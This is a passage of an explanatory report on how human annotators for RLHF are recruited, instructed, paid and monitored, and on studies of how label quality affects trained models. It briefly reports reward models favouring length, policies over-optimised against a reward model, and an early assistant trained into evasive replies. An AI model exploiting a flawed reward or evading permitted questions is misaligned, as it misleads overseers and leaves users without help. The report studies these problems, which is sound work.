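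Volunteers may want different things from a model than its users do. In the OpenAssistant survey, 89% of respondents were male and the median age was 26. Aya reached people in many more countries, but about 68% of its platform's users were men and more than two-thirds were aged 18 to 35. *You Get Who You Pay for* (Hsieh and Kocielnik, 2016) calls the wider problem of who chooses to take part participation bias. It also affects paid work, since workers choose which jobs to take, but a requester with a budget can pay to recruit people from underrepresented groups.

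An unrepresentative pool of annotators matters most when the labels are meant to show what the public prefers. A few very active volunteers make the problem worse, as they did on OpenAssistant, because their tastes count for far more than anyone else's.

Volunteers also choose their tasks. Writing opening prompts was so popular on OpenAssistant that the project used a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the published dataset, 52,159 (78%) were single prompts still waiting in the lottery. The team gave extra points for replying as the assistant, which took more effort and often some research. Aya asked people to focus on languages other than English, but English still had the most annotators. A company that needs thousands of comparisons between similar answers about tax rules probably can't rely on volunteers.

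### Collecting data through products and games

Santy and colleagues propose that requesters control individual tasks less and instead create settings where people produce useful data while pursuing their own goals. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, collects data about a home while cleaning it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are a rough equivalent for chat models, although the people who click them may differ from those who don't.

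Santy and colleagues suggest that requesters without such a product use games. In the ESP Game, introduced in 2004, thousands of players worked together to tag images. Their millions of labels helped improve Google's image search, which had previously relied only on filenames. Other researchers have used Minecraft to collect conversations between players, or added scores and competition to ordinary data tasks.

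Santy and colleagues don't test these proposals, and they know of no data-collection game that has lasted in machine learning. They do point to longer-lived projects in other fields, such as Zooniverse and the protein-folding game Foldit. They also warn that machine-learning researchers often don't know how to design an engaging game, and that a game could attract another unrepresentative group because different people and cultures enjoy different things.

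Payment is another difficulty. Santy and colleagues think that players should share in the value of their data, but worry that people who expect money will start playing for the money. They suggest recognising contributions afterwards, much like the surprise reward in the drawing experiment. The recognition would stop being a surprise once players learned to expect it.

A game built on preference comparisons would also need a way to keep score. Awarding points for matching other players would have the same drawback as paying bonuses for agreement, since players with unusual preferences would score better by hiding them.

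## What are annotators of commercial AI models told today, and how do they work?

Companies that sell chat models still buy human judgements on a large scale, often through vendors. Their annotators rate and compare the models' answers, so this is real RLHF work, unlike spotting planets or training a Tetris player. Outsiders know about it from leaked documents, annotators who talked to journalists, and a union survey. These sources describe how companies organise the work but contain almost nothing on how accurate the labels are.

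### Do annotators know whose model they are training?

Vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, and pay some of them hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that some assignments for OpenAI pay more than $50 an hour. But *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour among the 160 U.S. data workers it surveyed.

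Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, doesn't reveal its clients, although AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* cites documents that point to Google and Meta. Annotators can sometimes work out who the client is. Some of Scale's instruction manuals still carried Google's branding even though they were supposed to hide the client's name, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Four people who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots through Outlier and another platform, Alignerr, told Business Insider that they saw more unredacted personal data on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies (a comparison repeated in Fortune, 2025), so they must have known which projects were Meta's.

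People who rate answers from Google's Gemini models for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic also know that the models are Google's, but they are not Google employees. In 2025 some of them lost their jobs, and others complained that managers had stopped them from discussing pay. Google said both times that the workers' employers were responsible for their working conditions, as Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* and Fortune (2025) report.

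### What annotators hear about the aim

Some annotators get a clear account of what the requester wants. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the replies. Leaked documents show that the contractors are training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as if it were human. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* adds that they are training it to use fewer emojis and more restrained language. Contractors write down what the user was trying to do, then score several versions of the reply from one to seven.

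These instructions give annotators an aim they can apply. An annotator who knows that OpenAI wants less flattery can mark down a warm, well-written reply that praises a hopeless business plan. The instructions also make clear that annotators should judge as OpenAI's designers would, so OpenAI can't learn from the ratings whether ChatGPT's users like emojis.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for companies that commission labels, also starts with the purpose, telling annotators that their preferences will be used to align a language model with users' expectations. It promises regular check-ins and feedback sessions over two months. Annotators write their own prompts in their area of expertise, rank the responses and explain each ranking, including any trade-offs. The template shows what a vendor considers good practice, but it isn't evidence that Mercor's clients follow it.

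The template says the project's goal is to learn which responses people prefer, but it also tells annotators to put helpfulness first, accuracy second and harmlessness third. It doesn't say whether annotators whose own priorities differ should report those or follow the order. On the rice question, the order could also lead annotators to choose the five tidy paragraphs, which may look more helpful but give the wrong storage time.

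A researcher who spent four years at a large labelling platform and gave a tutorial on RLHF with Lambert in 2023 thinks the main difficulty in labelling is getting annotators to understand the task as the requester does. In his view, good instructions state the goal, list the steps, show good and bad answers, and explain how to think about rare cases. He warns that few people write such instructions on the first attempt. Researchers may also have little experience of labelling. At the tutorial, everyone in the audience raised a hand when asked who wanted to do RLHF, but only five or ten people wanted to label the data.

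By his account, requesters are partly responsible for bad labels. Annotators who carefully follow vague instructions can still produce labels the requester doesn't want, as OpenAI's annotators may have done in 2019 when they rewarded copied sentences.

### Tasks outside an annotator's knowledge

In December 2024, Google reportedly changed what GlobalLogic's annotators should do with questions they couldn't judge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. Annotators had previously been told to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked, for example in coding or maths. The new guidance told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or if the task contained harmful material that required a special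 consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping a task was supposed to pass it to someone better qualified. Google answered that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work.

Google is right that someone with no medical training can judge the layout of a medical answer, but a problem arises when a requester combines the ratings. An annotator who knows nothing about food safety can honestly report that answer B on rice is clearer and better organised, and note that they couldn't check the storage time. If the requester ignores the note, B wins on presentation alone. The annotator followed the rules, but the result is the same as if they had taken a shortcut. Such ratings would favour tidiness over accuracy even if they were used only to measure a model.

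Outsiders can't tell which ratings go into training Gemini. Google says it uses human preference data after a model's initial training, but Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, gives Google a score of zero on explaining how it acquires its data.

Annotators elsewhere describe similar problems. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey covered data workers in general, so some may not have been labelling chat-model answers.

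### Time limits and withheld pay

The same survey asked about the estimated task times that some employers set. More than half of the workers who had such a limit felt that it was often too short for an accurate answer. Annotators of Google's chatbot, then called Bard, already had this complaint in 2023. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg report on annotators at two vendors, Appen and Accenture, some of whom earned as little as $14 an hour. According to an extract from the Bloomberg report, quoted on the technology site OSnews, they checked answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws, sometimes with only three minutes for each.

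Some annotators lose money if they take too long. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, under the pseudonym Victoria, who found work with a leading AI laboratory through a vendor. She had enjoyed watching her earnings rise on a dashboard. Then the client sharply cut the time for each task, withheld pay for any task that ran over, and tripled the number of workers on the project. Victoria thought the client wanted to make sure no task ever sat waiting.

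Suppose an annotator earns $3 for a comparison only if they finish it within ten minutes, and looking up how long rice keeps makes the comparison take 12 minutes. An annotator who looks it up every time completes five comparisons an hour and earns nothing, while one who picks the tidier answer after five minutes completes 12 and earns $36. In practice, annotators would probably check as much as they could in nine minutes and then guess. A bonus for accuracy would give them a reason to be careful only if it more than made up for the lost pay.

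Slower work isn't always better, and requesters need some protection against annotators who leave a task open while doing something else. Hourly pay with a minimum speed, as in OpenAI's 2020 project, limits idling but still pays annotators for the extra time a difficult comparison takes.

Unpaid waiting adds to the pressure on workers and gives them a good reason to accept tasks they don't understand. About two-thirds of the surveyed workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

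The survey has limits. Its sponsors campaign for better conditions, and people with complaints may have been more willing to answer. It also records whether workers thought they had enough time, but doesn't compare the labels of people who had more time with those of people who had less.

### Feedback, suspicion and dismissal

Mercor's promised feedback sessions would let annotators correct misunderstandings, but vendors sometimes have reason to say less. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes another leaked document, written for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. Reviewers write comments and feedback, so annotators apparently do hear about some of their mistakes. But if a reviewer suspects someone of using AI, the document forbids any explanation, because annotators who knew the signs could hide them.

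The signs include repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Explaining them would help people who cheat, just as revealing gold questions does. But keeping them secret hurts honest annotators, since someone who naturally writes repetitively can't fix a problem that nobody will describe. According to the document, reviewers should look at the overall pattern rather than rely on a single clue, which should reduce false accusations but won't prevent them all.

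Annotators may also learn little about why they lost their work. One of Cox's sources shared what they said was a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. In August 2025, Google's vendors cut more than 200 people working on Gemini and other products, in at least two rounds. Andrew Lauzon, who had started in March 2024, told WIRED that he asked for a reason and heard only that the project was ramping down.

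A company may end a contract simply because it has enough labels. It then loses what its annotators had learned about its standards, and the next group has to learn them from scratch. Lauzon's group were "super raters", and many had master's degrees or doctorates.

New annotators don't always get much help. Victoria described her training as steep and isolating, with no human guidance. Vendors also can't be certain that the person they trained is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch found a black market in annotators' accounts, where an advertisement showed an Outlier dashboard. A buyer could take over an account without having passed the vendor's checks or read the feedback on earlier tasks.

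### Annotators who ask a chat model

One of the OpenAI contractors who spoke to Cox said that using AI to do the work is the surest way to be removed from it. The contractor said that colleagues did it all the time and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects said people had lost their jobs for it. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

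These accounts don't give a rate. Some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so 200 dismissals would be less than 2% of the contractors on such a project. The number of dismissals also excludes anyone who wasn't caught and may include people who did nothing wrong. The leaked document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable.

Reviewers can inspect written work, but a preference comparison may record only a click. From the click alone, they couldn't tell an annotator who copied a chat model's choice from one who read both answers. Asking for a written explanation helps only a little, because a chat model can write that too.

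An annotator who asks a capable model about the rice question may learn that two weeks is far too long, and so might well give a better label than one who guesses. Consulting a model is riskier when the requester wants to correct a habit that chat models share. Project Lily's contractors are supposed to notice flattery and stock phrases. If they ask a chat model which reply is better, OpenAI may end up paying for labels that reflect the preferences it was trying to change. Many annotators consulting the same model would also make the same mistakes, and a requester could take their agreement as a sign of careful work.

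One contractor who admitted using AI told Cox that they had needed "a little boost". They said they took no joy in the work and didn't feel they were contributing to society. This fits the idea that a sense of purpose keeps people careful, but the contractor was explaining their own dismissal and might have done the same in a job they liked.

### Annotators who know the purpose and reject it

A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times ignored the responses and chose at random. The sabotage was possible because they knew what the labels were for. They doubted that their choices made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

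Deliberate sabotage does more damage than random clicking. If careful annotators pick the better output 90% of the time, an equally skilled saboteur picks it 10% of the time and a random clicker 50%. Each saboteur lowers average accuracy twice as much as a random clicker. One person's account is not enough to show how common sabotage is.

Milder doubts seem to be widespread. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. Almost three-quarters worried that AI would help to spread disinformation. Workers with these doubts may still label conscientiously, out of professional pride or because they want safer models. But in Chandler and Kapelner's cell-marking experiment, participation rose when workers were told the task would help cancer research, and requesters who explain the purpose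 of AI work can't assume that annotators will find it as worthwhile.

Some annotators share the aim of the work when they start. Harbin, a former GlobalLogic worker, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that she had wanted to help create more ethical guidelines for AI. She compared the work to marking an essay that a high-school student had plagiarised from the internet. She and about five other former workers said GlobalLogic hadn't treated them as respected professionals.

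### Why companies share so little

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this work secret. The instructions that Scale exposed included at least seven confidential manuals for Google, which described particular weaknesses in Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how annotators should deal with them. A competitor could have learned a good deal from these manuals. Another set of files contained 700 prompts that xAI was using to improve its chatbot's conversation. Project Lily's material is sensitive because it can include users' personal details that get past OpenAI's filter.

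Hiding the client's name may also protect the labels from bias. An annotator who likes or dislikes a company could favour or punish its model, especially when the other answer comes from a competitor. Annotators who want to please the client might choose whatever they think it prefers. In Treiman and colleagues' bargaining game, players changed their choices when they believed an AI would learn from them, which gives some support to this worry.

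Requesters split work into small pieces partly to save money, since they can spread simple tasks across a large pool of annotators. Splitting can also improve quality. Lambert's co-presenter recommends having one annotator write a response and another check it with the same instructions, because simple tasks are easier to explain, check and price. But each annotator then sees less of the whole, so one who only checks grammar has no reason to notice the wrong storage time.

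A requester can protect its product and its users' privacy without hiding what it wants the model to do, which annotators need to know to choose between two answers. Annotators can learn from Mercor's template what their preferences will be used for, even though it refers only to "our large language model" and doesn't name a company. Project Lily's rules on flattery would work just as well without OpenAI's name.

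### What is known about the labels

The most direct evidence of poor work comes from internal Scale AI documents, which the business magazine Inc. obtained and Futurism summarises. They cover "Bulba Experts", a program that supplied training data to Google and that Scale was supposed to staff with specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Many of these contributors were still paid.

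Because these are internal records, they are stronger evidence than a former worker's recollection. They show that a large vendor received a lot of bad work and paid for some of it, but not how much of that work reached Google, whether Google filtered it out, or whether it changed a model. The program is more than two years old, and vendors may have improved their checks since then. Cox's reporting from September 2026 shows that AI-written work is still a problem, but that vendors now look for it and dismiss people over it.

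AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that workers' lack of control over their work leads to riskier AI systems. This is plausible, because people with three minutes and no training will miss errors that an expert with an hour would catch, but a survey of workers can't establish it. Establishing it would require a vendor to give randomly chosen annotators more time or better instructions and compare their labels on items that experts had already checked.

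Companies often know little about what annotators are told or how they work. Liu and colleagues write that quality control for this kind of data depends on an honour code or on laborious checks by experts, and that engineers usually treat the labels they receive as correct. Scale AI's *RLHF*, a guide for its clients, includes a sample of the data they receive. The sample contains scores for each response on qualities such as truthfulness and tone, and records which response the annotator preferred, how strongly, and why. It shows when the task was created and completed, but has no field for who labelled it, how many minutes they spent, or which version of the instructions they had read. With those three details, a client could check whether labels got worse after someone cut the time limit.

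## How much does careless labelling change the trained model?

Every way of improving labels requires a requester to spend money on bonuses, use researchers' time or discard work, which is only worthwhile if better labels produce a better model. Studies of this link using text summaries, harm ratings, simulated walking and maths problems have had mixed results. In some tests, removing the weaker labels made no difference or made the model worse. In others, unreliable comparisons left preference training with almost no benefit. None of these studies changed annotators' motivation and then trained models on their labels, so they show how errors affect a model but not how many errors unmotivated people make.

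### Answers that may not be preferences

RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences and that the task captures them. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that both assumptions often fail. They draw on survey research such as a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

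The researchers place annotators' responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which reveal nothing about a person's values, to genuine preferences. They treat errors caused by the task or by inattention as a separate problem. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chat-model replies out of 100.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example, with one person's scores for the same reply | Suggested treatment |
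|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact | A misunderstood task or unread reply | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
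| Genuine preference | A real view, sometimes still unsettled | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests. A requester can repeat a question later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or ask several questions that involve the same value. Someone with a settled view should respond much the same way each time. But the tests can't detect an annotator who consistently judges the wrong thing, such as someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". An annotator who always picks the longer answer would also pass the repetition, rewording and order tests.

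In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers describe only inconsistent responses, and the classification depended on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They matched the prompt, reply and model, but don't mention matching the earlier conversation. So someone who scored the same polite reply to "Thank you" at 50 once and 100 another time may have been scoring the advice that came before it.

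Researchers tested whether rewording a prompt changes people's scores, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

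### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points. Both figures probably overstate the effect.

The 13 points are the gap between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves were the same size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

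The 18.6% is harder to trace. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all annotators, using only the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. If the 18.6% adds these two counts together, the dataset has about 150 prompts, and removing the inconsistent half flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half of the annotators could also flip some close verdicts, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

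Inconsistency isn't proof of low effort, partly because of how the researchers measured it. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme / average variance of equally large random groups of that person's scores

A value near 1 means a person's scores varied as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. A question about where a bank's chief executive went to college and one about the personal details a school records could both come under privacy, but their average scores were 6 and 51. Someone who reads both carefully and scores them differently will look less consistent than someone who gives 60 to anything about privacy. This may partly explain why the more consistent annotators also gave higher harm scores (a correlation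 of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score).

Ghafouri and colleagues also reject inattention as a full explanation. They say that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that wording and subject affected how common they were. Personal characteristics such as age, education and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. A person can think hard about whether a neutral reply is balanced or evasive and reach a different conclusion the next time. A bonus might make annotators read a reply that merely repeats the question, but it can't give them a settled opinion on a subject such as Kanye West.

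The researchers leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

### OpenAI's weaker labels were worth keeping

OpenAI had already tried filtering preference labels in its 2020 summarization project. Annotators marked how confident they were in each choice, and Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each annotator, above which they expected that person's labels to agree with the researchers' labels 80% of the time. They then trained reward models without the labels below the threshold. The low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth including. Leaving out annotators who agreed less with the researchers didn't help either.

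One reason is that filtering leaves less data. Each doubling of the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. On that trend, discarding a quarter of the labels would lower accuracy by about half a point, so the remaining labels would have to be clean enough to offset that loss. OpenAI made a similar trade-off by usually buying only one label per comparison. Three labels would have been more reliable, but the same money would have covered a third as many comparisons.

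The researchers had already trained the annotators and fired the lowest performers, so there were few careless labels left to filter out. On the hardest comparisons, even the weakest remaining annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The result therefore doesn't show that careless labels are harmless.

Stiennon and colleagues also judged the reward model by how well it predicted labels from the same pool of annotators. If those annotators shared a bias, a reward model that copied it would have scored well.

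Another of their tests did reveal a bias towards longer summaries. They asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. Overall, people chose the improved summary 84.1% of the time and the larger reward model 82.8%. When the edit shortened the summary, people still chose it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model chose it only 62.6%. OpenAI's trained policies also wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about five points of their advantage over human-written ones. Careful annotators could have produced this result, since a longer summary usually covers more of the post, but the reward model preferred length more strongly than people did.

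### Fifty votes on a simulated walker

In an Apple study, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) also found little benefit from filtering labels by agreement, though their task was training a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people watched each pair of video clips and chose the better one, called a tie or said they couldn't tell. The researchers used the most common response as the label. They compared these labels with synthetic ones from a program that always chose the clip with the higher score under the task's official scoring rule.

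After the first round, the researchers had 173 usable pairs for each task. They trained the figure on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. A score of 1 means the figure performed as well as one trained directly on the official scoring rule.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
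| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on random pairs worked better than training on high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the small difference for running was within the normal variation between training runs. Using only the pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly worse. Perhaps the pairs that everyone agrees on show only obvious differences, so a model trained on them learns less about subtle ones.

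This study tested the effect of removing difficult items, not careless annotators. Each pair had fifty votes, which had already cancelled out most random clicking. That can't happen when a company buys only one label per comparison, so the study provides little evidence about how careless annotators would affect such a company's model.

Even fifty votes may not correct some labelling errors. Human and synthetic labels produced similar results until the last of the ten rounds. After that round, the figures trained on human labels did worse, averaging 0.61 for standing against 0.96 with synthetic labels, 0.80 against 0.91 for walking, and 0.53 against 0.60 for running. Yet people agreed with each other much more in the last round than in the first, with chance-corrected agreement rising from about 0.1 to 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues also noticed that the figure people had taught to walk was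 actually running, with both feet off the ground. More votes won't correct that error if most viewers miss it.

The comparison favours the synthetic labels, because the same scoring rule produced them and scored the results. People with a different idea of what counts as standing well would have lost points however carefully they watched.

### When unreliable comparisons reach the model

The clearest evidence that label quality affects a language model comes from *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* by Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025). They trained a model on maths word problems with known answers and varied only the reliability of the comparisons. A small language model served as an unreliable labeller, making all the comparisons in one version and half in another. In a third version, the labels always favoured the better answer.

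The model first learned from worked examples, many of them wrong because another small model had written them. The researchers then trained it on the comparisons with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO improved the model when the comparisons were perfect, but unreliable comparisons led to little or no improvement in any of four settings, which covered maths, database code and safe replies to instructions.

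Ye and colleagues trace this to a setting in DPO that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty is weak, the model can change a lot, but it also learns the labeller's mistakes. A strong penalty limits that damage but also keeps the model from unlearning errors it learned from its worked examples. Weaker penalties gave better results when the comparisons were perfect, but when they were unreliable, only a narrow range of penalties gave any improvement.

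OpenAI saw a similar problem with its summaries in 2020. As it trained policies harder against the reward model, people at first liked the summaries more, then less. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries people liked less.

Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to correct the worked examples instead:

1. Split the worked examples into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
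2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it wasn't trained on, so that it can't just repeat errors it has memorised.
3. Ask an annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the old answer if the annotator prefers the new one. The researchers changed at most 15% of the answers in a round.
4. Train a fresh model on the revised examples, then repeat the process.

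With this method, a mistaken comparison spoils only one worked example, and the next model starts afresh instead of building on the last one's errors. The method works because models trained on flawed examples were often more accurate than the examples. It outperformed DPO in all four settings. Replacing answers without asking the labeller made the model worse, so even the unreliable comparisons were somewhat useful.

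The researchers repeated the test with paid workers, who had only one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One worker described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. GPT-4o judged the results, and refinement again did better than DPO.

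However, the human results most resembled the simulations where the worked examples were unreliable but the comparisons were good. People could apparently still compare simple answers in under a minute. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hurried comparisons ruin preference training. The researchers also didn't test RLHF with a separate reward model. In the simulations, the small model's mistakes came from a lack of ability rather than carelessness. The same model made every comparison, so its errors probably followed patterns, as the errors of annotators who share a shortcut would.

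### Items, people and the question asked

Disagreement can come from the item, the annotator or how the question is asked, and a requester who filters labels without knowing the source may remove the wrong ones. Dsouza and Kovatchev could partly separate these sources because the same students both chose between chat-model answers and scored each answer alone. Disagreement on a pair under one method was only weakly correlated with disagreement under the other (0.2), which suggests that few pairs were ambiguous in themselves.

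The form of the question seems to affect even the same person's answers. Students reversed their preference between the two methods on 12% of pairs, and on another 28% they had a preference under only one method. The study didn't repeat either method, so some students may just have changed their minds.

Filtering made these labels look better than they were. The researchers removed the 13% of pairs on which students' choices disagreed most, which almost inevitably raised agreement between students (kappa), from 0.40 to 0.64. But when they excluded pairs that had caused large disagreements under either method, the rate at which students' choices matched their own scores rose only from 60% to 62%, so the filtered dataset was hardly a better record of what each student preferred.

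### Errors that cancel out and views that disappear

Independent errors partly cancel out when votes are combined. If careful annotators are right 90% of the time and 30% of the pool clicks at random, a single vote is right 78% of the time, a majority of three 88%, and a majority of five 93%. A reward model does some of this averaging itself, because it learns from thousands of similar items. This could explain why OpenAI gained nothing by dropping its weaker labels.

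Errors that most annotators share don't cancel out when more labels are collected. OpenAI's 2019 summariser learned from 60,000 labels to copy text from its sources, and more labels of the same sort would only have reinforced the copying. The same applies to the walking figure that ran, if most viewers overlooked the same fault.

Filtering annotators by agreement is a poor remedy for shared errors because it keeps the people who make them. It can also remove people with sincere minority views before it removes careless ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer longer answers, 30 prefer shorter ones and ten click at random. When two correct answers differ only in length, the longer one gets about 65 votes. The 30 who prefer shorter answers disagree with the majority every time, while the random clickers agree with it half the time. A requester who drops the 30 annotators with the lowest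 agreement will lose everyone who prefers shorter answers and keep all the random clickers. The longer answer's lead in the reward model would rise from 0.6 to 2.6 points.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators could have a similar effect. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators also considered the prompts less harmful. If that was their honest opinion, removing them would make the verdicts stricter but no more accurate.

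Repeating items is fairer to annotators in the minority because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier answers instead of with other people's. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But repeating items mostly catches random clicking, which does less damage than a shortcut that many annotators share.

### Which errors does poor motivation cause?

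An annotator who wants to save effort can click at random or follow an easy rule, and there are signs of both. Random key presses could explain why people who saw the uncertainty graph trained poor Tetris agents. One of OpenAI's contractors admitted to sometimes choosing replies at random. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their annotators checked for copied text instead of judging summaries.

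Quality checks may make shortcuts more common among the annotators who remain, because gold questions catch people who click randomly sooner than people who pick the longer or tidier answer. If so, the carelessness left in commercial data would mostly be the harmful kind that averaging can't remove. This is an inference from incentives, and the evidence for it is weak. Even the preference for copied text found in 2019 could have come from annotators misunderstanding the task.

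Shared errors also don't require poor motivation. Anthropic's early crowd workers rewarded evasive replies while apparently following the researchers' instructions. More motivated workers might have followed those instructions more faithfully and made the assistant more evasive.
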